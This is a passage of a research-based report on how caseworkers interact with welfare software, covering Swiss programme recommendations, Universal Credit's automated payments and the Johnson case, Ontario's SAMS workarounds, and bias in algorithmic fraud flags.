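Lechner and Smith's findings helped persuade the Swiss government to try giving caseworkers the predictions. Behncke and colleagues ran the trial in 21 employment offices from May or June to December 2005. They randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the predictions and used another 137 as a control group. Two offices in Geneva hardly used the system, so the main results exclude them.

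The researchers built the predictions from the records of about 460,000 people who had registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. For each client, a web page showed the expected months of stable employment over the next year after each type of programme, or with no programme for now. In one example, the estimate was 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job search course. The page marked the best options in green and the worst in red. Several options could be green if the data could not separate them, and the caseworker was then meant to rely more on other considerations. Caseworkers had a one-hour introduction and were free to choose any option.

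Caseworkers who could see the tool's recommendations chose the programmes they would have chosen anyway. The first programme they assigned within 90 days matched the top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers, the same rate as in the control group, whose caseworkers could not see the recommendations. It matched any of the green options for 29% of jobseekers in both groups. Without a control group, these coincidental matches with the top recommendation might have looked like modest use of the tool.

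One reason is that caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37% of their clients, and 21 of the 142 caseworkers who had both access and clients never opened any. But even when caseworkers did open them, the researchers found no reliable effect on the choice of programme and no clear effect on employment. Caseworkers chose whose predictions to open, so the researchers used the random assignment of caseworkers to correct for differences between those clients and the rest.

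Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers were too confident in their own experience or saw the tool as a threat to their independence. Overconfidence would be understandable, because caseworkers often lose track of clients who find a job or move away, and so rarely learn how a programme worked out. The database, by contrast, covered whole careers across the country.

Caseworkers also had good reasons to be sceptical of the tool, which treated German lessons for a newly arrived immigrant and business English for a Swiss manager as the same kind of programme. Courses and providers had changed since 2003, and caseworkers knew more about waiting lists and the right level for each client. But these are reasons to adapt recommendations, and caseworkers who did so would still have matched them more often than the control group did.

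Because caseworkers did not follow the predictions, the trial could not show whether following them would have helped jobseekers. Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers a bonus for complying during a pilot. This would be a sensible way to test the predictions but a poor permanent policy, because it would give caseworkers a reason to follow recommendations they believed to be wrong.

### Systems that leave caseworkers less choice

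Some agencies have given software more authority. Behncke and colleagues describe a system that the United States introduced nationwide in 1994. It ranks new claimants of unemployment benefits by how likely they are to use up their entitlement, and automatically refers those at the top for help until the places run out. A randomised study in Kentucky found that the system shortened benefit claims by 2.2 weeks. This is evidence that the referrals were useful, but not that the ranking chose people better than caseworkers would have.

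A pilot in Michigan came closer to testing a rule by comparing targeted with random referrals for people on welfare. An evaluation suggested that targeting improved employment at a reasonable cost. If caseworkers do no better than chance, as in the Swiss and Belgian studies, the rule would presumably have outperformed them too, but the pilot did not compare the two.

Voluntary systems have tended not to last. Canada developed one in the 1990s that left every decision to staff, but they still feared for their jobs, partly because the ministry was about to reorganise. There were also worries about data security. The government deleted the database in 2002 without ever testing the system in the field. The state of Georgia tested a similar tool in two career centres but soon dropped it, during a recession that brought a surge of claims.

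Poland used software to profile jobseekers from 2014 to 2019. According to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights, the software gave each piece of information about a jobseeker between 0 and 8 points and used the total to assign the person one of three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. HIIG, a German institute for internet research, reports that 2% of jobseekers were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

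Counsellors rarely changed a profile, but they supplied much of the information behind it. The interview seemed to consist of open questions, but the counsellor matched the jobseeker's replies to preset answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer choices from jobseekers to prevent abuse. Like the Spanish police officers who fill in VioGén's form, a counsellor could therefore have influenced the result by choosing a different answer, without recording an override.

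Hiding the answers from jobseekers also made mistakes harder to catch, because they could not see how a counsellor had interpreted what they said. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, studied statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It called for a right to appeal against the profile, which would have involved the jobseeker, the person best placed to notice a wrong answer.

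### What a better assignment rule would not replace

Most of these studies measure the success of a choice by months in work, but caseworkers often have other goals. In a survey that Behncke and colleagues cite, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve their personal situation. Another 35% named lasting employment, and only 25% named a quick return to work, which Swiss law emphasises. A caseworker may send a lonely client to a course mainly to get him out of the house, and this will count as a mistake under a rule based on months in work.

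That does not settle which goal should prevail. Caseworkers spend public money under an act of parliament, and jobseekers in Switzerland can lose benefits if they refuse a programme. If the agency wants to favour the worst-off, it can write that priority into a rule and estimate how much employment would be lost, as Cockx and colleagues did for people with long records of unemployment. When caseworkers make the same trade-off privately, nobody knows how much employment is lost, and they may treat similar clients differently.

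Managers can also cause poor matches through the targets they set. The Flemish employment service gave caseworkers targets such as having 70% of trainees in work within six months of finishing a course. Caseworkers can meet such a target most easily by choosing people like Carla, who would probably find a job anyway. Choosing Ben would do more good but would worsen the caseworker's record.

Assigning jobseekers to programmes is only part of a caseworker's job. Lagerstrom, in *How important are caseworkers*, estimated that a Swedish jobseeker's chance of having a job within a year is about 13% higher with a caseworker who is one standard deviation better than average. The successful caseworkers tended to help with the job search instead of sending people to training. Cederlöf, Söderström and Vikström (2021), in *What makes a good caseworker?*, also found sizeable differences between caseworkers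 in Sweden. Many offices there assign jobseekers by date of birth, so good caseworkers do not simply get easier clients. Caseworkers with two years of experience did better than those with less. Ziegler (2025), in *How Do Caseworkers Affect Job Search Outcomes?*, used a similar arrangement in Austria to measure how much individual caseworkers affect the people they advise.

Even if caseworkers are poor at predicting who will gain from a course, a rule that improved the choice of course could easily do more harm than good if it made good caseworkers leave or clients stop confiding in them. In Switzerland, the estimated benefit from reassigning existing places is only about three days of work per person in a year, so even small side effects of this kind could outweigh it. The case for a rule is stronger in Flanders, where the people it would reassign stood to gain much more. An agency there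 could use the rule to recommend who should get training, and leave caseworkers to choose the exact course and record why someone should not go.

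## Universal Credit staff and decisions they cannot change

The Swiss caseworkers could ignore a statistical recommendation. Staff who run Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, have much less control over what their software produces. Every month the software calculates each household's payment and sends it without anyone having to approve the amount.

Universal Credit replaced six older benefits and tax credits, and had more than 6 million claimants by 2023. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) divides the work among three main kinds of staff. Work coaches in jobcentres set out what claimants must do to find work, and check that they do it. Case managers administer claims, including payments, mostly from service centres. Decision makers rule on disputed or difficult points and rarely deal with claimants directly.

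Work coaches can rewrite a claimant's duties as they see fit, but a formula sets the amount of money the claimant gets. The claimant can't appeal to a tribunal against the new duties, and has to ask for an internal review, complain or go to court.

### What the software does and what staff do by hand

Child Poverty Action Group's *You reap what you code*, published in June 2023, describes the process in detail. The group is a charity that campaigns on benefits and takes test cases to court. Its researchers used interviews, internal DWP documents and cases that advisers had sent in.

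Employers report each wage payment to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which passes the data to the DWP. Universal Credit runs in "assessment periods", which last a month and normally start on the day of the month when the person first claimed. Just after each period ends, the software adds up the wages reported in it and calculates:

*award = maximum amount − taper rate × (earnings − work allowance)*

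The maximum amount covers living costs, with additions for rent, children and other needs. The work allowance is what parents and people with limited capability for work can earn before their award starts to fall. The taper rate is the share of further earnings that the DWP takes off the award. It was 63% in 2020 and 55% by 2023. The software also subtracts other income, penalties and debt repayments, then sends the result to the payment system.

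Staff still did several other jobs by hand, at least in part:

| Task | Who or what did it in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Working out how much of a student's loans and grants to count | A work coach or case manager, who could refer it to a decision maker |
| Carrying over an earlier finding that someone was too ill to work | Staff, by hand |
| Confirming a claimant's children | Staff, but only for all the children in a declaration at once |
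| Adding the extra amount for carers | Nobody, in many cases, until the claimant reported being a carer, although the software already deducted their carer's allowance |
| Moving a second monthly wage to another assessment period | Software alerted a case manager, who had to act |

Involving a person did not make these decisions reliable. One student asked twice whether her award was correct, and staff said it was. They had miscalculated her student income, and she ended up owing £10,000. The DWP can recover such overpayments even when its staff caused them. The monthly statement showed student income and other income as a single figure, so students could hardly check the calculation.

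### Two paydays in one month

The best-documented failure of the automatic calculation affected people with regular wages. Danielle Johnson, a single mother, applied for Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work as a school dinner lady. Her assessment periods therefore ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her £472 on the last working day of each month.

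If the last day of the month fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her wages arrived early. They then landed in the same assessment period as the previous month's wages, and the next period had none. Her maximum award was about £950 and her work allowance at the time was £192, so the formula gives:

| Wages in the assessment period | Earnings above the work allowance | Deduction at 63% | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
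| None | £0 | £0 | £950 |
| One | £280 | £176 | £774 |
| Two | £752 | £474 | £476 |

Her actual awards were close to this, at just over £900, about £750 and about £480.

Johnson's high and low awards did not cancel out, because she could use only one work allowance in a period with two wages and none in a period without wages. Each time this happened she lost 63% of £192, or £121. Someone with her dates had four periods without wages in 2018, for a total loss of £484. Johnson put her loss at about £500 a year.

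The swings also steered Claire Woods, who had the same problem, away from a better career, although the benefit was meant to encourage people to work. Her combined income from wages and benefit was £1,978 for one assessment period and £1,281 for another. She wanted to become an occupational therapist, which required experience in the National Health Service, but the service pays its staff on the last working day of the month. She took jobs at a livestock auction and a café instead, because their paydays did not clash with her assessment periods.

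### What the courts made of the computer

Johnson, Woods and two other single mothers took the DWP to court in 2018. Child Poverty Action Group acted for three of them.

They won in the Divisional Court in January 2019. Under the regulations, the calculation had to be "based on" the amounts received in the assessment period. The court thought this allowed an adjustment when two months' wages fell in the same period. On that reading, officials had always had the power to correct the award but had misunderstood the law.

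The Court of Appeal rejected this interpretation in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), which ended the case. Lady Justice Rose accepted the DWP's argument that the regulation was meant to let a computer calculate awards without an officer judging which month each payment belonged to. The Divisional Court's reading gave no guidance on when an adjustment was needed in cases such as a salesperson's bonus for six months' work or a tradesman's instalments paid after a job was finished. Rose agreed with the Divisional Court that administrative cost could not change what the law meant, but held that the aim of automating the system was legitimate evidence of the regulation's purpose.

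The regulations let officials replace HMRC's figures if those were late or wrong, but the figures for these women were on time and correct. If the Court of Appeal was right, a case manager who fully understood the problem still had no legal power to fix it.

The women still won, on a different ground. The DWP's barrister conceded that the result was arbitrary and that no policy required it. The department argued that other considerations, including the cost of changing the software, outweighed fixing it. Griffiths (2021) reports in *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* that the department said it would have to redesign the system "essentially from scratch", at a cost of more than £7 million. The judges did not accept this and held that it was irrational not to make an exception.

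At £484 each, about 14,500 people in Johnson's position would lose £7 million in a year. But the department saved what they lost, so it had little financial reason to make the repair until a court forced it to.

The court did not rule against automation, although Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, describes the case as a collision between automated processes and the realities of claimants' lives. Griffiths points out that the claimants won because the effects contradicted the policy of making work pay, and that similar challenges to the fixed monthly period have since failed.

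### A new power that staff did not always use

Three days after the judgment, the minister Will Quince confirmed in the House of Commons that the DWP would not appeal (*Universal Credit* debate, 2020). A written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* dates the new regulations to 20 October 2020. They took effect on 16 November and let the DWP move a monthly wage from one assessment period to another. They did not help people with weekly or four-weekly wages, although Griffiths found that these people's awards could fluctuate too.

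The new rules also did not apply retrospectively. In the Upper Tribunal case *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), a hospital records assistant challenged four decisions that awarded her nothing, all for periods before the new rules applied. The DWP argued that the old regulations still applied to her. The judge disagreed because the Court of Appeal had declared the old method unlawful for people in her position. He ordered the DWP to decide her entitlement again.

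At first, staff moved wages by hand when a claimant asked, but the DWP did not tell claimants that they could ask. Since August 2021, the software has looked for double wages and created a task for the case manager. The DWP had planned to automate the whole correction, but found that about a quarter of cases were not straightforward, so leaving the final step to a person was sensible. Child Poverty Action Group says this design seems to have solved the problem for most people.

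In one case, however, the software created no task because the claimant had received double wages more than once, so the pattern no longer counted as unusual. This is a serious flaw, because people who have the problem repeatedly most need the correction. The case manager should have stepped in manually but did not.

Another claimant lost her whole award four times because two wage payments were counted in one assessment period. When she complained in spring 2023, staff first told her that nothing could be done, although by then the law had allowed a correction for more than two years. Someone at the DWP later told her that a correction was possible.

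### Whose account this is

Most evidence about these encounters comes from claimants and the advisers who help them. Child Poverty Action Group collects many of its cases through an "Early Warning System", where advisers report problems they have seen. This is a good way to find out what can go wrong and why, but it over-represents failures because people whose awards are correct have little reason to see an adviser.

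Griffiths and her colleagues drew on a broader group, interviewing 90 claimants, mostly couples, from 53 households in England and Scotland in late 2018 and early 2019. They spoke to 63 of them again in autumn 2020. They were studying how couples managed work, care and money, not automation, but problems with the monthly calculation came up. Participants said that staff often could not explain why an award had fallen or stopped, and that a problem solved one month could return the next. The sample is still too small and too specific to establish how common this was.

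The Administrative Fairness Lab's *Administrative Fairness in the Digital Welfare State* (2024) draws on interviews with 12 senior DWP officials, 19 advisers and 19 claimants. The officials mainly described Universal Credit as a service that should be easy to use, quick and accurate. Advisers cared most about whether people got what the law entitled them to. One adviser wanted the DWP to trust its frontline staff more and "see the IT as a tool rather than a dictator". Another conceded that the process seemed to work for the vast majority, but compared this to an airport ignoring one crash because 99 planes landed safely.

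The system can handle large numbers. Griffiths cites DWP figures showing that, after 3.7 million people applied at the start of the pandemic, the department paid more than nine in ten eligible claims in full and on time. Automation helped, but so did 10,000 Universal Credit staff and thousands of civil servants whom the government moved from other work.

None of these projects offers much direct evidence from work coaches or case managers. The Administrative Fairness Lab interviewed senior officials and notes that frontline staff may see things differently. Griffiths interviewed claimants, and Child Poverty Action Group relies mainly on claimants, advisers and correspondence with the DWP. We therefore know a fair amount about what staff told people but much less about why they said it.

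### Three meanings of "computer says no"

The phrase "computer says no" can describe three different problems, which need different remedies.

Sometimes the law prevents staff from changing the result, as it did with double wages before November 2020. In other cases, only the software prevents it. One family was waiting for proof of a 17-year-old's education during the school holidays. Because staff could confirm only a whole declaration, the family also lost the payments for their 12-year-old, although nobody doubted that the younger child qualified. The DWP told Child Poverty Action Group that this was a design issue, not a legal or policy decision. More training would not have let the case manager approve one child within that declaration, because that required the DWP to change the software.

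Staff sometimes do not know that they can help. Claimants could get around the problem with children by declaring only the children they had proof for and adding the others later, but this worked only if someone at the DWP knew about it and told the family. Similarly, a woman who could not get into her online account rang the DWP twice about accepting her new work commitments. Neither official offered to take her agreement by phone, and her award ended.

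Staff can also learn the wrong rule from software. If a claimant missed the first interview about their evidence, the case manager got an on-screen task to close the claim after a month. The task included "failed to attend initial interview" as the reason and a note that no decision maker was needed. But a missed interview alone is not a legal ground for refusal. Staff are supposed to look at the evidence they already have and refuse the claim only if that evidence is insufficient.

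In 2019, the DWP refused about 9% of claims because people had not booked this interview and another 2% because they had not attended. Some of those people would not have qualified anyway, so the figures don't show how many lost money they were owed, but they do show that a drop-down menu can affect many claims. The case managers had the authority to consider each claim properly, but the software guided them to a quicker and probably unlawful answer.

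The third possibility is that staff use the system to avoid responsibility. A claimant called Yasmin (not her real name) found that the DWP had counted four months of earnings in one assessment period. Staff told her the fault was HMRC's or her employer's and had nothing to do with them. Her employer produced receipts for what it had reported, and HMRC confirmed that its figure differed from the one Universal Credit was using. Another claimant asked how staff had arrived at her award and was told it was none of her business.

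These answers left claimants to investigate a government database by themselves, but they don't prove that anyone was avoiding blame. The person who spoke to Yasmin may have seen only a total on a screen and believed it came from HMRC. Employers and HMRC do make mistakes, so staff are often right to point to them. To tell whether staff were avoiding responsibility, a researcher would need to know what they could see and what they were allowed to do at the time.

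How the DWP thinks about awards may make this kind of answer more likely. The Administrative Fairness Lab found that senior officials talked much less about making decisions than about maintaining a good relationship with claimants. Legally, though, changing an award requires a new decision, which the claimant can challenge. If staff think of the monthly amount as something the system produces, everyone can easily feel that somebody else decided it.

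Senior people can also cite the system as a reason not to change something. Quince said that changing monthly assessment was "not operationally deliverable". Neil Couling, the official in charge of Universal Credit, said that the month-long period was integral to how the benefit worked and tampering with it would put millions of payments at risk. These objections may well hold for abandoning monthly assessment altogether, but the DWP had also resisted a much smaller exception for double wages, which it managed to introduce within five months of losing in court. A case manager who says that the system does not allow something may be stating a fact, but the department owns the system and may only mean that it does not want to pay for the change.

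The DWP could find out which problem it has by giving case managers test claims with known errors, much as the EDPS suggests for other automated systems. Some would try to correct the award and find that the software or the rules stopped them. Others would not look for a correction, or would tell the claimant to ring HMRC. The DWP could then briefly interview them to find out whether they knew they had another option.

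## How caseworkers work around system errors

When their software miscalculated a payment, caseworkers in Ontario, Canada, could change what they entered, or pay the client by another route, until the amount was right. Universal Credit staff often lacked this option.

The Social Assistance Management System (SAMS) is software that calculates what each client should get by applying the rules of two benefit programmes, Ontario Works and the Ontario Disability Support Program, to the facts that caseworkers enter. It doesn't make predictions. The province switched to it overnight in November 2014, and about 11,000 staff then depended on it to pay roughly 900,000 people.

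### What SAMS got wrong

The Auditor General of Ontario's *SAMS—Social Assistance Management System* (2015) lists 2,353 serious defects, meaning faults that produced a wrong result. The ministry knew about 737 of them before the launch but thought further delay was the greater risk. The client data transferred from the old system also contained about 114,000 errors.

SAMS took $32 a month from one client to recover a $2,900 overpayment that the client had never received. It paid another client double for three months because it had two files on that client. It notified two people who lived together that they owed $8,736 each, when they owed $664 each.

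By October 2015, SAMS had made about $140 million in calculation errors, $89 million too high and $51 million too low (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). Caseworkers had already corrected an unknown part of these errors, so the total is not the amount that clients wrongly gained or lost. According to Global News' *No one disciplined for Ontario SAMS problems that cost $52M to fix*, SAMS queued $20 million in overpayments soon after the launch, but only $382,000 of that went out.

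### Thirty-four steps to restore an address

The ministry had written instructions for 27 workarounds by the launch and added 59 more by the end of December. Caseworkers invented others for defects that the ministry did not know about. If a client's address had not transferred from the old system, SAMS could declare the client ineligible, and restoring the address took 34 steps. When SAMS rejected a client because it mishandled a single day in jail, correcting the error took 17 steps.

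Some workarounds involved false entries. SAMS required a school name for every child in a family, including babies, so caseworkers typed "fake school". They also made up addresses for homeless clients. The Auditor General classed these problems as design flaws, which would remain even after the ministry fixed every defect.

The most common workaround was to pay a client's monthly total by hand as an "undefined benefit", which the ministry had meant as a last resort. By the end of July 2015, caseworkers had used it almost half a million times to pay about $130 million. Clients could pay their rent, but the records no longer showed how much of the money was for shelter, heating or anything else.

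All this took time away from clients. Between May 2014 and May 2015, appointments fell from 612 to 325 at one office the auditors visited and from 862 to 500 at another, and caseworkers mostly blamed SAMS. Their monthly check of benefit payments took two and a half hours, up from 20 minutes under the old system. In CUPE's *SAMS workers' survey charts decline in service quality for social assistance recipients*, 97% of respondents said the design of SAMS left them less time for face-to-face planning. CUPE is a union that represents many of these workers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The appointment counts are therefore better evidence, even though they come from only two offices.

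Caseworkers adjusted their entries to get the decisions they thought right, as well as to get around defects. *Displacement as Regulation* (Raso, 2017), a qualitative study of decisions in Ontario Works, found that they learned to translate a client's situation into entries that would produce the decision they favoured, based on the client's needs and their own reading of welfare law. Colleagues knew these techniques well, but programme managers, auditors and clients could not see them.

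A caseworker's reading of the law can be wrong. Suppose a caseworker has to record whether two people who share a flat are a couple, which affects their benefits. An entry of "roommates" looks the same in the record whether the evidence was mixed or clearly showed a couple. In the first case, the entry may be a sound use of discretion, but in the second it gives the couple money that the legislature decided they should not have.

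### Repair and gaming

It helps to separate three practices that staff and researchers often call workarounds:

| Practice | What the caseworker does | Example | What the official record then shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Restores the result that the rules and the facts require | Paying the correct total as an undefined benefit | The right total, but not what it was for |
| Gaming | Changes an input to get a preferred result that the rules would not give | Exaggerating a child's needs so that the foster parents earn more | A child with greater needs than the real one |
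| Shadow record | Keeps information where the software does not use it | Tracking review dates in a private spreadsheet | An incomplete file |

One way to tell whether a workaround repairs an error or games the system is to compare its result with what a correctly working program would have produced from the true facts. A caseworker who enters "fake school" for a toddler records something false but is repairing an error, because the toddler's family is entitled to apply.

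*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of research at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin, where Saxena observed 80 staff meetings and interviewed 20 people. Caseworkers there had to complete a 104-item assessment called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths) within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new placement, and then every six months. Its designers meant the assessment to help professionals discuss a child's needs and plan care. The state's algorithm also used the answers to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster care and set the rate that foster parents received.

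Once the score determined how much foster parents were paid, people started to negotiate over it. Some foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child expected the same for the next, and pressed case managers to score the child accordingly. Caseworkers also raised scores on their own initiative, because rates were low, good foster homes were scarce and another move could harm the child. Newer staff learned from experienced colleagues how to do this without attracting suspicion. The payment rule also made honest scoring harder, because the rate fell when a child's behaviour improved, so foster parents could lose money after helping a child settle.

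Staff also changed scores to fit the places available. When the algorithm recommended a residential centre that had no openings, they altered the answers until it recommended a group home or foster home. The child then had somewhere to sleep, but perhaps with people who could not manage the child's needs. The changes also hid the shortage, because the recommendations now understated the demand for residential centres.

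Some cases are harder to classify. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. CANS covered only behaviour over the past 30 days, so staff raised the score in advance. This is gaming by the test above, because true answers would have produced a lower score. But the need was real, and the main fault was in a rule that made no allowance for a predictable illness.

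Saxena and Guha call these practices "gamification" but prefer to see them as repair work, because caseworkers took on extra labour to make the algorithm serve their clients. That probably describes most caseworkers' motives fairly. For oversight, though, the result also matters, and a foster parent who simply demanded the usual rate could get it through the same false answers.

A computer log could hardly have revealed any of this, because it would have shown a complete assessment and a payment that followed correctly from it. Researchers learned of it by interviewing staff about what they had done, but interviews can't establish how many scores staff inflated or by how much. The study also concentrated on experienced people because most case managers quit within two years. Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, so the study may be a better guide to what veterans knew than to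 what a typical newcomer did.

### How a successful repair hides the fault

A caseworker who has found a way around a defect to pay a client has little reason to report it. In Ontario, reporting defects was often pointless. The help desk had received almost 30,000 calls by July 2015, but its staff had no working knowledge of SAMS, and the ministry had not yet reviewed 11,500 of the calls. Many caseworkers told the auditors that they had stopped calling. The calls were much easier to overlook than formal warnings to managers, yet they were the ministry's main source of information about defects. Similarly, screeners in Allegheny County compensated for many wrong risk scores without anyone learning that the software was faulty.

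Caseworkers' workarounds also made it harder to correct the system later. Suppose SAMS calculated a client's monthly benefit as $570 instead of $600, and the caseworker made sure that the client got $600. When the ministry fixed the defect, SAMS recalculated past months and found the client $30 short. If it had paid the difference automatically, the client would have received it twice. If SAMS had calculated too much and the caseworker had lowered the payment, SAMS might have recovered money that the client never had. The ministry therefore suspended these automatic corrections, so clients whose caseworkers had missed the error had to wait for someone to look at their files.

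The Auditor General of Ontario's follow-up audit, *SAMS—Social Assistance Management System* (2017), indicates roughly how many errors caseworkers may have missed. Consultants reviewed the $140 million and concluded that staff might not have applied a workaround to about $59 million of it. Between June and December 2016, the ministry checked 61% of that sum and reported that clients had ended up with the right amounts. The auditors found the same in their own sample. The errors seem to have been corrected, but some people may have waited up to two years for benefits meant to cover food and rent.

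Workarounds can also make fraud harder to detect. An undefined benefit looks the same in the accounts whether a caseworker used it to correct an error, favour a client or steal. Staff need some freedom to repair mistakes, but they don't need access to every client's bank details. When the auditors finished their work in 2015, caseworkers could still open any of the province's 900,000 or so client files and change the bank account number, although the ministry believed it had closed this gap.

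When staff alter inputs, they can also mislead anyone who later uses the data. Suppose a foster child's true needs score falls from 30 to 20 after six months of therapy, but the caseworker leaves it at 30 to protect the foster parents' income. An evaluator would conclude that the therapy did nothing. The unchanged score could also harm the child directly. A clinical therapist in Wisconsin complained that people made decisions when scores showed no improvement. A model trained on such files would partly learn what foster parents had negotiated.

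### Facts that the software cannot find

Shadow records usually begin as a sensible precaution. SAMS was supposed to remind caseworkers of the tasks due each day, but it produced hundreds of reminders, many about other people's cases, so caseworkers set up their own reminders in Outlook or kept a spreadsheet.

Some offices relied on such spreadsheets for years. OMSSA's *Shining a Light on SAMS Data* (2024), an article by an analyst at the City of Ottawa, describes "hundreds of manual Excel trackers". Each caseworker kept a list of clients and review dates, and supervisors had to check every list to see whether staff were meeting their targets. The provincial reports were no better, because the totals on two pages of the same report did not match and nobody in Ottawa knew which was right.

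A note inside the official system can also be a kind of shadow record if the software does not use it. Ombudsman Toronto's *An investigation into the City's handling of a resident's social assistance overpayments* (2025) concerns a mother referred to as Dina. From 2013 to 2020, caseworkers noted that her adult child was studying, which could make the child's earnings exempt, but none of them entered this properly in SAMS. In 2022 a new caseworker saw the earnings but not the exemption, and in January 2023 the city told Dina that she owed $25,546.

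Dina rang the caseworker, who accepted within two weeks that $12,739 of the debt was wrong. But the official who then reviewed the case internally relied on the caseworker's notes, which colleagues found hard to follow. The official did not speak to Dina or check the individual overpayments, and confirmed the full $25,546 although SAMS already showed a lower figure. The city reversed the last $2,391 only in June 2025, after the investigation had begun.

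Ombudsman Toronto blames poor records, communication and supervision, not workarounds, and one family's case cannot show how common such mistakes are. But the case does show how much can depend on one caseworker finding an old note. Repairing system errors also depends on the individual caseworker. A client whose caseworker knows the 34 steps gets paid, while a client with identical facts and a less experienced caseworker may not, and cannot ask for the workaround because clients do not know it exists.

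Ontario has not replaced SAMS. By December 2016, the ministry had fixed the 771 defects left over from the first audit, but by mid-2017 it was working on 196 new ones and had spent about $294 million on the system. In an August 2026 ministry memo, *Technology Updates to the Social Assistance Digital Application*, Sharma and Laxamana (2026) told local offices to continue processing certain applications in SAMS. In a question-and-answer sheet dated the same day, the Ministry of Children, Community and Social Services promised further improvements to SAMS.

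Ottawa made better use of its caseworkers' knowledge. It built dashboards from the province's daily data and gave them to more than 150 caseworkers before their supervisors could see them. The caseworkers spotted errors quickly because they knew their clients, and analysts corrected the figures before a supervisor could wrongly conclude that someone had fallen behind.

The province could use a similar approach to decide which defects to fix first. If SAMS prompted caseworkers for a reason and a benefit type whenever they issued an undefined benefit, the ministry could count the reasons. This would add another step to an already slow process, and caseworkers would probably answer honestly only if managers treated the entries as reports of system faults rather than as evidence against them.

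## Fraud checks that begin with an algorithmic flag

Ontario's caseworkers could often spot a wrong payment because they knew the client, but fraud investigators usually meet a claimant only after something has marked the claim as suspicious. Confirmation bias may then lead an investigator who expects fraud to read innocent facts as evidence of it. Staff also never see the errors in claims that nobody picked out, so the agency's records come to reflect which claims it chose to check.

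### Reading a file that is already suspect

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. Amnesty International (2021) reports in *Xenophobic Machines* that these staff got no information about why an application had scored highly, such as whether the problem was the family's income or the hours of care. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff could have discounted a high score if they had known it was due to nationality, but without a reason they could only search the whole file for something wrong.

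A hypothetical example shows how investigators' suspicion can increase false accusations and make the software look more accurate. Suppose software flags 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong and 900 are correct. Investigators find all 100 wrong claims, but 180 of the correct ones contain something ambiguous, such as a missing receipt. Investigators with an open mind hold this against the claimant in a tenth of those cases, so they wrongly accuse 18 people and confirm 118 flags in total. Investigators who have been told that the claims are suspicious do so in half of those cases, so they wrongly accuse 90 people and confirm 190 flags. The software then appears to be right 19% of the time instead of 12%. If the agency trains a new model on these results, the training data will include the errors caused by the investigators' suspicion.

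Bias could enter the checks on Dutch student grants at several stages. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO used a risk profile to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while living with their parents. The profile scored students on type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Staff then chose by hand which students to check further, and investigators visited their homes. In 2024, audits by the consultancy PwC and the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit found that students with a migration background were over-represented in the checks, although the profile did not use their origin. The government apologised and agreed to refund students.

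To find the cause of such a disparity, auditors have to look at each stage separately, because the effects multiply. In a hypothetical case with two groups of 1,000 students, the profile gives a high score to 200 students in the first group and 100 in the second. Staff choose 60% of the high scorers in the first group for a visit, but only 40% in the second, so investigators visit 120 students from the first group and 40 from the second. The profile accounts for a factor of 2 in this threefold difference, and the staff for a factor of 1.5. If the agency scrapped the profile but the staff kept their habits, some of the disparity would probably remain.

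Home visits are harder to assess. A nearly empty wardrobe may mean that a student lives with her parents, or that she took her laundry home for the weekend. If investigators find misuse in a quarter of their visits to each group, the selection may have been equally accurate for both, or investigators may have interpreted empty wardrobes more harshly in one group. To find out which, investigators would also have to visit some random students, without knowing which students the profile had flagged.

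### How records repeat old choices

Selection can create a false difference between groups even if every review is fair and accurate. Suppose an agency pays 10,000 people in each of two groups, and 5% of the claims in each group are wrong. It picks claims at random within each group, but reviews four times as many in group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims that are wrong | 500 | 500 |
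| Claims reviewed | 800 | 200 |
| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 460 | 490 |

A model trained on these counts, with every unreviewed claim treated as correct, estimates an error rate of 0.4% in group A and 0.1% in group B, a fourfold difference that does not exist. If the agency divides next year's 1,000 reviews in proportion to the errors it found, it will again review 800 claims in group A and 200 in group B, find about 40 and 10 errors, and conclude that the model was right. If it sends all 1,000 reviews to the group with the most recorded errors, it will find about 50 errors in group A and none in group B.

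The agency can correct the comparison in this example by dividing the errors by the number of reviews, which gives 5% for both groups. But this works only because the agency picked claims at random within each group. Real investigators pick the claims that look most suspicious. If the 200 reviews in group B had covered only those claims and found 20 errors, the rate would have been 10%, and group B would wrongly have looked twice as error-prone as group A. The records alone can't show which way an agency chose its claims.

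Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is that your final decision?*, explain why a human decision at the end of a process does not settle how automated the process is. They consider profiling in several stages, where software might sort cases before a person sees some of them, and raise five difficulties for the European data protection rule on decisions based solely on automated processing. First, a process may generally involve a person but be fully automatic for some of those it affects. Second, it can be unclear which stage contains "the decision". Third, a stage may matter greatly for some people and not at all for others, so it is unclear whether to judge its importance by what it could do or by what it did in a particular case. Fourth, an early automatic stage can rule out results that a person might have chosen later. Fifth, everyone may neglect the earlier stages by concentrating on the last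 one.

When software flags a claimant for possible fraud, the claimant may have to find documents and wait for money, even if a caseworker later approves the claim. The caseworker can end this burden but cannot undo it, and has no say over who is flagged.

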